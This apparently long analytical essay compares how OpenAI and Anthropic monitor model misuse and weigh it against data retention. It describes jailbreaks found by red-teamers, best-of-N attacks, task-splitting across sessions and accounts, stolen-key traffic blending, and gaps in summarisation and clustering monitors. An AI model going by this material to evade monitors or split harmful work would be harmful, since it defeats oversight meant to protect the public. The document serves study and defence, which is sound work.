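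This flexibility takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. To avoid keeping users waiting, OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoner alongside the reply and steps in if it finds a problem, which gives up part of the advantage of checking before delivery. The reasoner also makes many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a hard test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same content and got credit only if every verdict was right. The company's internal reasoner succeeded 52.2% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning succeeded 43.2% of the time.

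In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that, like Anthropic's probe, use the model's internal activations. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to resume or block it. OpenAI kept this system for GPT-6 Astra in September.

On a test set of difficult cases, GPT-5.6's whole monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards with access to the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers would not have. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it was shown, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

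Tighter checks catch more misuse but also refuse more harmless requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested biology requests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

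### Many steps, many checks

An imperfect check on each exchange might still stop a long operation. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI assumes that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn faces rapidly growing effort. If a check had an 80% chance of stopping each harmful step, independently of the others, an attacker would get ten steps in a row past it about once in ten million tries.

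However, the attacker can retry each blocked step. If a failure doesn't affect later tries, each step takes five tries on average, and all ten steps take about fifty. Retrying becomes difficult only if the provider counts the failures and eventually suspends the account, and that count is already a small account history. Universal jailbreaks remove the need to retry because they work at every step, which is why both companies concentrate on finding them.

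The odds of catching a split task are worse, because the classifier refuses each step about as often as it refuses harmless questions. At the 0.05% rate measured on Claude's traffic, someone who asked a hundred such questions would have about a 5% chance of being refused even once. The chance is probably somewhat higher in practice, because questions close to a sensitive subject draw more false alarms. The user also gets answers of full quality, because plain questions need no disguise.

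### Whether the pieces are available elsewhere

Someone who favours judging single exchanges can accept all this and reply that the pieces don't matter much. A model's contribution to a crime is the chance that the criminal succeeds with its help minus the chance without it. If a textbook explains battery chemistry, a model that refuses to explain it barely lowers the criminal's chance of success, but it also denies an answer to every honest student who asks. Libraries lend chemistry books without asking what else the reader has borrowed. On this argument, a provider should block answers that are dangerous in themselves and allow harmless ones, whatever somebody might build from them.

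The argument is strong for common knowledge but weaker for the work that people increasingly want from capable models. While testing GPT-6 Astra's ability to write exploits, OpenAI found that the model had discovered two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and used them in an attack. Nobody could have looked those flaws up, but an exchange classifier should recognise a request to attack a browser, so this example alone doesn't defeat the argument. The difficult cases are hard questions that look innocent, such as why a program crashes on a particular file or why a cell culture keeps dying at the same stage. No textbook has the answer, because it depends on the asker's own program or culture.

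In its biological threat model, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer of defence. This partly supports the counterfactual argument, since one answer may add little. But it also means that a series of answers may add a great deal, even when no single one would be worth blocking.

A provider could keep judging exchanges singly and refuse hard questions in dangerous fields. OpenAI partly does this by restricting, by default, troubleshooting of respiratory virus experiments and help with improved methods for growing toxins. Honest virologists ask these questions too, so the company runs programmes that give verified researchers wider access. A similar programme, Daybreak Blue, serves security defenders. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that, on tasks that involved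 writing a demonstration exploit, the model completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The same request then gets a different answer depending on who sends it. Judging exchanges singly therefore loses two of its main attractions, equal treatment and no reliance on identity, in the fields where the stakes are highest.

Availability also depends on time and effort. A person might take a year to find all the pieces of a plan in libraries but only an afternoon to get them from a model. Many people who would give up on the library search would finish with the model's help, and researchers have tried to measure this gain for split tasks. If every provider answers because the others would, the pieces are available everywhere only because the providers all reasoned the same way.

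### When the next step comes in a new conversation

Exchange classifiers catch many questions that are split into scattered pieces, because the attacker needs the model to put the pieces together in a reply that the classifier reads. But a user who splits a task across sessions combines the answers without the model's help. The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ did not test this, because testers were paid only for replies that contained forbidden detail, not for innocent answers collected from separate chats.

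OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, which includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. The company has also worked on safeguards that use context from other conversations. An exchange classifier cannot use that context, however well it assesses the current conversation.

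## The case for judging an account's whole history

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*). Like the robot-builder's questions, neither stands out alone. A network administrator might well ask both, and so might someone planning a break-in.

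Anthropic goes further in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), arguing that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. This was its reason for the 30-day retention rule, which it has since relaxed for eligible business customers. In a post quoted in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, made the weaker claim that anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. If history makes detection easier but isn't necessary for it, a provider might get much of the benefit by improving its checks on single exchanges or conversations.

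Both companies had commercial reasons to play the problem down. In a passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. OpenAI was promoting zero data retention when it acknowledged the same problem. Companies seldom invent a problem that makes their product harder to sell, so their agreement is some evidence that the problem is real. But OpenAI was also presenting its own solution, and neither company included measurements in its statement.

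### Repeated attempts

Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the account's log would also contain nearly 300 failed versions of the same question, which would be easy to notice.

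Few innocent users reword a forbidden question 300 times, so this pattern should be fairly easy to recognise, perhaps even without keeping the text. The provider could count refusals and store a short numerical fingerprint of each prompt that changes little when the wording changes little. Espionage and extortion are harder to detect this way because the requests differ from one another. To connect them, a provider needs their content or at least a good summary of it.

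### Three operations that Anthropic disrupted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which it calls GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance, government and other fields. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates studying computing. The group took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

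The group ran several lines of work in parallel. In one, AI agents took apart the software of security products and network appliances to look for unknown flaws. A single step might be a request to turn one component back into readable code and check it for mistakes, which security researchers and students do legitimately. In another line of work, the group tried to exploit the same appliances at government organisations around the world. The research looks much more suspicious to a monitor that can connect it to those attempts. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say how it found them.

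These operators used a lead agent to split the reconnaissance among many subagents, each of which presumably received only what it needed. Legitimate software teams use agents in the same way, so splitting work is not in itself a sign of misuse. The group also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that each session could resume in the middle of the campaign. A monitor that read one whole session might therefore have seen much of the campaign's history. This makes the case weaker evidence for judging account histories than it first appears, since monitoring single conversations might have been enough.

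An operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, shows more clearly why an account's history is needed. One account used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fabricated news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A typical request asked for a news story rewritten to a set length and format with a few internal links, as many honest website owners might ask. Across the account's requests, however, the operation rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences and published the versions through newsrooms that claimed to be independent. Even a very good classifier can't detect that contradiction from a single article.

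Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. Some of the most useful evidence came from outside its own records. On one day in September 2025, the websites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single operator. The account's history showed the articles together, but Anthropic doesn't say that a monitor flagged the account by reading that history. The operation had attracted few real readers by the time Anthropic stopped it.

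In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to run the daily output of the radio station Radio Lengo Songo. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. The requests for pro-Russian and anti-French talking points could also have come from a journalist who held those views. But the account's other activity included employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, a recurring effort to track opposition politicians, and forged government documents. Anthropic linked the operator to an influence organisation that it assesses is controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service.

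Anthropic first identified this network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that studies Russian mercenary activity. The case supports keeping records, because without them Anthropic could not have compared the tip with the account's past conversations. It is not evidence that automated monitors find such operations by reading those records, because outside investigators found this one first.

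### What a narrower check might have caught

Many of the requests in these operations would look bad on their own. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it evaded them. An exchange classifier should recognise a request to hide malware from antivirus software, unless the wording disguises the purpose. Claude refused when the operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

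Something similar happened with a firm that sold an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. A refusal followed by a softer version of the same request is more suspicious than either message alone. If both messages came in the same session, a monitor would need only that conversation to catch the pattern.

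For the operations above, Anthropic does not report whether its real-time classifiers had already flagged any exchanges, how many flags each account collected, or when. Providers rarely publish such figures, and without them outsiders cannot work out how many operations a per-message system would have caught. Controlled experiments can compare per-message and whole-history monitors by running both on the same activity. Anthropic studied part of the question in an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, completed in March 2026 according to *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of its past safety commitments. It had already stated that offering zero retention to every customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse.

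The cases show even less about misuse that escaped detection. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel operations, not typical ones, and could not include any that nobody noticed. Only one case involved Claude Fable or Mythos, and it was illicit distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. That could be because the safeguards on those models worked or because misuse of them went undetected. It also means that nearly all the cases come from models outside the 30-day rule, so they are evidence of what Anthropic could do with the records it already had, not of what the rule added.

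Tips from outside investigators could help a provider estimate how many operations its monitors miss. If investigators independently discovered ten operations and the monitors had already flagged six, the monitors' estimated recall would be about 60%. The estimate would be biased if outsiders tended to find the same conspicuous operations that monitors find, or only those that monitors miss. Even so, it would be more informative than a list of successes, and a provider could publish it without describing its detection methods.

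### Stolen credentials and failed checks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the company's most direct claim that wider monitoring catches what narrower monitoring misses. Anthropic argues that cyber campaigns and work toward biological weapons may look harmful only when someone reads the requests in sequence. It also describes attackers who take over a customer's account or key and use it against that customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. Anthropic has encountered such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. The security blog ai.rud.is summarizes the report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

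The claim gives only "several", not a rate, and doesn't include a count of the attacks that exchange classifiers stopped. It is still plausible, because even better classifiers would struggle to detect the misuse of stolen credentials. A thief might ask for a script that exports mailboxes or changes login settings, just as the customer's own administrators do. The request is harmful because of who is sending it. The best clue may be a change in the account's behavior, which a monitor can notice only if it has some record of how the account normally behaves.

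Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes comparisons of this kind, in which investigators look for unusual spikes against an account's typical usage. Finding a spike doesn't require guessing what a series of questions is for. Much misuse monitoring reduces customers' privacy to protect strangers, but this kind also benefits the customer directly, since a business whose API key has been stolen may be the victim.

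Attackers have already tried to make their traffic blend in. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys to mix its requests with the owners' traffic. If a thief sends 1,000 requests a day through one key that normally carries 10,000, traffic rises by 10%, which a monitor might notice. Spread over twenty such keys, the increase is 0.5% per key, which would probably be lost among ordinary daily changes. The content might still reveal the theft, for instance if a key normally used for a shop's customer-service chatbot were used to ask about breaking into websites.

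In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic does not say how it discovered this campaign or the hacktivist's. The length of both suggests that stolen credentials are hard to recognise, even for a company looking for them.

Stored conversations also let a provider check again after a safeguard fails. ai.rud.is describes one such failure from the Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for traffic from the outside companies that supply Anthropic with human feedback on its models. This covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious exchanges to go back to.

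Anthropic could check for misuse only because it had retained transcripts. A newer classifier flagged 62 of them that did not come from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those. How reassuring this result is depends on the classifier's recall and on how it processed the transcripts. Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks. A search that scored transcripts one at a time would be poorly suited to finding such activity.

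### Making the volume readable

An account's history is useful only if it can be analysed, and Anthropic says its classifiers must handle trillions of tokens. It uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. The company applies this to computer use, where Claude operates a computer for the user, and to potentially harmful cyber activity. It says the method helps it detect automated influence operations and other misuse that may look like a violation only in aggregate.

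Suppose an account has 5,000 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Summarising each conversation in 100 tokens leaves 500,000 tokens. A model could then summarise these summaries in groups of fifty, at 200 tokens per group, which leaves 20,000 tokens, few enough for a model to read at once. The first round still processes all 20 million tokens, but it reads each conversation only once and can work on many at the same time.

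The weakness is that the first summariser has to select details before anyone has compared the conversations. For the robot-builder, a note that the user asked about battery chemistry probably keeps enough. For the fabricated news sites, a note that the user asked for a rewritten article about a mineral deal would omit the political slant, so the contradiction between versions would be lost too. Each further round of summarising can lose more. If a clue has a 90% chance of surviving each round, two clues that must both survive two rounds do so about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A provider can reduce the loss by telling the summariser to preserve details such as targets, tools and political slant, but this works only for schemes somebody has anticipated.

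Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by broad topic so that staff can study how people use Claude while protecting users' privacy. It suits a different problem, misuse spread across many accounts. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated political news, using a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, which implies at least 100 batches. If the operator spread 100 batches evenly, each account would contain only three or four, so a summary of one account would show a small part of the operation. Clustering could bring all the nearly identical batches together. Anthropic found the operation through internal investigations but does not say whether clustering played a part.

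Clustering groups questions by topic rather than purpose, so it does poorly when the parts of a task cover different topics, as the robot-builder's do. Hierarchical summarisation can connect questions on different topics, but only if they come from the same account. Someone who splits a task by topic and spreads it over several accounts may escape both methods.

Anthropic's 2025 description includes no accuracy figures for either method. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful accounts that each method flags for investigators. Accuracy at sorting conversations by topic would not measure this, since a tool could label every conversation correctly and still fail to connect two steps of the same plan.

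Providers can also save computation by reading only a sample of requests. Anthropic does this when it monitors its own internal use of its models. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers 0.2% of one category of traffic. If a provider sampled customers' requests independently at that rate, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one step of a hundred-step operation, but less than a 2% chance of including two or more. A sample can therefore be large enough to estimate how common a type of misuse is but nearly useless for connecting the steps of a single operation.

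## The case against providers keeping and reading histories

To connect the steps of a split task, a provider has to keep everybody's conversations, because it can't tell in advance whose will matter. In the earlier example, with 100 misusers among 100,000 accounts, it would store the histories of 999 innocent users for each misuser. Opponents of retention think the harm outweighs the benefit even if the monitors work well, because stored records expose innocent people to risks whether or not a monitor flags them.

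### What can happen to a stored conversation

An attacker can steal any data stored on a server, and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September 2026, illustrates the second risk with The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users with no part in the suit had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it never had their data. A deletion schedule is therefore weaker protection than it looks, since a court can suspend it for many users at once.

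Employees of the provider might also read the records. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic allows only a few approved reviewers to read retained conversations, for example after an automated system has flagged them. It records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The log should deter snooping, but reviewers can still read conversations that were flagged by mistake. Shorter retention reduces this risk by leaving less to read. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026, after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

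Providers can also find new uses for the records they keep. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission, but those promises don't limit what counts as misuse. The provider defines misuse, and a broader definition would send more conversations to reviewers. One complaint in the September article is that businesses can't tell when Anthropic might change its definition.

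The 30-day limit also has a large exception. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Suppose a business sends 10,000 requests a day and the classifiers flag one in a thousand. After two years, the provider would hold 300,000 requests from the past 30 days and about 7,000 older ones kept because they were flagged. If most flags are wrong, which easily happens when misuse is rare, the records kept longest would mostly describe innocent work.

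Some firms may not be free to accept these risks for their clients. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A business that lets an additional company store its sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. The Next Web says that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and under the rules for health and financial records.

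Regulation doesn't always require deletion, however. Anthropic's arrangement for American health records relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and lets the company retain data. For many regulated firms, the obstacle is who holds the records and who may open them, so a different custodian might satisfy these firms.

### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, its most capable, on every platform that offered them. This changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn retention on before they could use Claude Fable 5. They could do so for a single workspace and keep ZDR for the rest. Under the original rule, data retained on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform stayed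 with the cloud provider, not on Anthropic's own servers.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to the September article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles and keeps some of the questions private, also chose not to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed those questions. Its test would lose much of its value if the questions got out, however honest the company holding them was. The foundation's objection was unrelated to being investigated for misuse.

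In mid-August Anthropic said that the risk to its business would be greatest if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI took the opposite approach and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The Next Web reported that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

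News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked the next day. On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the records in storage the customer controls. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pressure from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. The system entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

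In the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention at all. This is in tension with its argument that effective detection requires stored data. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk for a few months, or it may have decided that it needed their business. Either way, it weighed the need for histories against other concerns, at least for customers it knew.

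OpenAI and Anthropic were closer in August than they had seemed. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thought they disagreed about how much raw text a provider needs in addition to the warning signals. In Gogia's account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep only the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

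### What ordinary retention and plain ZDR involve

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other companies' software uses its models through the API. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

Plain ZDR leaves only the automated checks on each interaction, and providers still store some content under it. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged sessions applies even to ZDR customers. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as such and has people review them.

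Customers can also send data outside ZDR by accident, because some features can't work without storage. When a customer submits a large batch of requests to Claude for later processing, for instance, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. Under its older ZDR arrangement, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A programmer who switches to batch processing to save money could therefore cause Anthropic to store confidential text while the programmer's own company lawyers believe it stores none.

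### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

A request first goes through the same automated checks as any other ZDR request. The text then goes into storage that the customer controls and must set up beforehand. OpenAI also described a second version, in which the text sits on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

Automated software then examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, it sends the customer a full alert and sends OpenAI the alert's category and severity, without any of the text. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account, and its staff don't get the text even then. The customer can investigate using its own records and can choose to share some of them to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

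OpenAI's current terms qualify the promise it made in August. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after telling them in writing. It then applies what it calls Private Retention, keeping their text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excluding it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can also impose Safety Retention, under which it may keep text that its classifiers flag and its staff may read it. A business that chooses OpenAI for its zero-retention policy is therefore relying partly on OpenAI not invoking these clauses.

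### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

This system sends conversation records to storage in the customer's own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 or Google Cloud storage bucket. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit logs and can encrypt the records with its own keys.

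Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. According to the September article, Anthropic planned to keep the 30-day requirement, but The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if 30 days is a minimum.

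When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team retrieves the report and decides what to do, with no review by Anthropic's staff. For Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring software and the data never leaves that company's environment.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A business gets only those it turns on, so two companies using the system could have quite different protection. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and moving the data.

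| | Ordinary retention | Plain ZDR | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits afterwards | With the AI provider or cloud provider, usually for up to 30 days | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions for flagged or legally required material | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Usually the provider; some customers can supply their own | No stored text to encrypt | The customer | The customer |
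| What reads the text | The provider's software, and approved staff in some cases | Software checking each interaction as it happens | Software checking related interactions together | Software checking a rolling window of traffic |
| What the AI provider's staff can learn | The text itself, through controlled access | Limited signals, plus any flagged text the provider keeps | Category and severity of an alert | No conversation text |
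| Who reviews a flag | The provider | The provider, often without the text | OpenAI from the signal, the customer from its records | The customer |
| How a customer can contest it | The provider can check the stored text | The customer must supply the text, if it kept a copy | The customer can share text with OpenAI | The customer's own staff assess the flag first |

### Software still has to read the text

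Even if a company promises that its employees can't see the text, its systems may still be able to. The September article emphasises this distinction because software has to decrypt the conversations to scan them, wherever they are.

Customer-managed keys don't change this. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes how a customer creates such a key in Amazon's key service and then gives Anthropic access to it. The customer controls that access and can withdraw it, but until then Anthropic's systems can use the key. The customer's privacy depends on which program uses the key and what that program sends out.

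Technical measures can narrow this gap. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption with two other technologies. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a program's memory while it runs, so that whoever operates the machine can't read it. Remote attestation lets the machine prove to an outsider which program it is running. A bank could then release its key only to a machine that proved it was running the agreed monitor.

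Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is harmless. Somebody still has to inspect the code, which changes over time. If the provider updates the monitor to catch a new kind of attack, the bank can either inspect the new version first, which delays the fix, or accept updates automatically, which means trusting the provider again. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundary of trust. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. It urged providers to allow attestation of everything the system's security depends on.

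The signal that leaves can also reveal something. If an alert can have one of ten categories and one of three severities, there are thirty possible alerts, and each carries at most about five bits of information, far less than a page of text. But the provider writes the categories, and a narrow enough category, such as questions about a planned merger, would reveal a secret in a single alert. Small leaks also add up over many alerts, much as an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from harmless replies. A customer would therefore need to know every category and what triggers it. In early September, neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for treating something as unsafe or as a cyberattack.

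At that time the companies had published few technical details. OpenAI had promised a white paper for that month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to one, along with a setup guide. This answers part of the complaint, but a white paper only describes a design, and confirming that the running system matches it requires inspecting the system. Gogia considered the architecture entirely feasible, because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, and thought the hard part was verifying it.

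Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September, and none appears to have come out since. OpenAI has a recent SOC 2 report, a standard outside examination of a company's security and privacy controls, but it covers the year to 30 June 2026, which ended seven weeks before the preview of Private Safety Processing. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Those evaluations could show whether the monitors catch misuse, but finding out whether an employee could get at a customer's text would require different tests.

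### When the customer investigates itself

Sending flags to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. If someone has stolen a bank's key, for instance, the bank's staff can check whether an administrator really made the requests. They can also check whether an employee is misusing the company's account. The customer is probably a better investigator in these cases than the provider, which doesn't know who the customer's employees are or what their jobs involve.

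Sending Safety Cases to the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If a company like the advertising agency behind the fabricated news sites received its own Safety Cases, it would learn that the monitor had flagged it and could change its behaviour until the alerts stopped. This may be rare, because only eligible organisations can use the system and a provider can vet them first. But vetting relies on a company's reputation, and a reputable firm can still have a department that does something harmful with its managers' approval.

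OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. But OpenAI must then decide from a category and a severity whether to cut off a customer. If the alert is wrong, the customer's best defence is to hand over the text. A law firm flagged for hacking because it is defending an accused hacker might have to choose between losing access to the model and disclosing its client's papers. The design protects privacy much better for customers who are never flagged than for those who are wrongly flagged.

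The customer also holds the evidence. Anthropic calls the records it sends to customers' storage "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering. A seal could reveal that someone had altered a record, but it couldn't stop the customer from deleting it. A monitor could treat missing records as suspicious, and a provider could require customers to keep their records in order to use the model. Both measures would give the provider more of the control that the design was meant to leave with the customer.

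Customer storage also moves some of the original risks to the customer. A business that had ZDR and kept no logs of its own must now hold weeks of its most sensitive prompts, which a hacker can steal or a court can order it to produce. The September article asks whether someone suing the AI company could also reach the logs on a customer's servers, a question that neither company had addressed. American courts can generally demand documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and lawyers could argue over whether a provider controls a customer's storage if its software has permission to read it.

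Large companies can manage these duties more easily than small ones. A bank has a security team that can read Safety Cases as they arrive, while a start-up with ten employees may leave these alerts unopened. Gogia observed that zero retention moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it. The design process also favoured large firms. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working out who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look.

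### Consumer accounts

Neither new design covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a personal account. Private Safety Processing doesn't change the data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and ZDR never applied to those plans. Anthropic's consumer plans have no ZDR option either, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. Businesses that refused the 30-day rule got a new policy within twelve weeks. Individuals who object can stop using the product, but they have no comparable power to negotiate.

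Consumers may have more at stake than businesses do. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and the 2025 preservation order covered conversations that individuals had deliberately deleted. An individual may also have nobody to help with a mistaken flag, whereas a business has lawyers. The consequences can go beyond a lost account. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that human reviewers read ChatGPT conversations in which someone appears to be planning to harm others, and that they may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Such a referral might save a life, but if the reviewer has misread fiction or a bitter joke, it might send officers to an innocent person's home.

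The business designs would be hard to adapt for individuals. An individual has no security team to receive an alert, so a Safety Case about a fraudster would go to the fraudster. The provider could encrypt each person's history with their own key and receive only a category and severity, as in the second version of OpenAI's design. It could suspend an account on that basis, with a high risk of error. Calling the police because of a label, when nobody had read the conversation, would be reckless.

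A provider could also keep less data. It could store running scores instead of text, which would be enough to catch repeated attempts but not a well-split task. Or it could delete the text after seven days instead of 30, so that a thief, a court or a curious employee could reach at most a week of someone's conversations instead of a month. But the monitor would then have access to at most about a quarter of a month-long campaign at any time.

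## How much more misuse is caught across sessions

Whether histories justify the loss of privacy depends on how much extra misuse they expose. Providers haven't published that figure, so the best estimates come from four studies in which researchers built the histories themselves and therefore knew which ones contained misuse. All four made every piece of the split task available to the detector, an assumption that favours detection. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that stateful monitors have done well in tests where they receive the whole history across which the attacker shares answers.

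### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

Brown and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice biology questions to measure how much an attack improves a weak model's score. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. As in the attack Glukhov and colleagues described in 2024, a weak, unguarded model splits each question into parts and uses a strong, guarded model's answers to those parts to choose an answer. The gain is the share of questions the weak model gets right this way minus the share it gets right alone.

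The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as guessing. When it answered the pieces itself, it got between 28% and 33% of the questions right. With GPT-5 answering the pieces, it got 45% right, or 51% after the researchers improved the method. GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and the best of four standard jailbreaks raised that to 19%. On models that refuse less, jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting the questions. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, the best jailbreak got 89% of the questions right and splitting got 82%.

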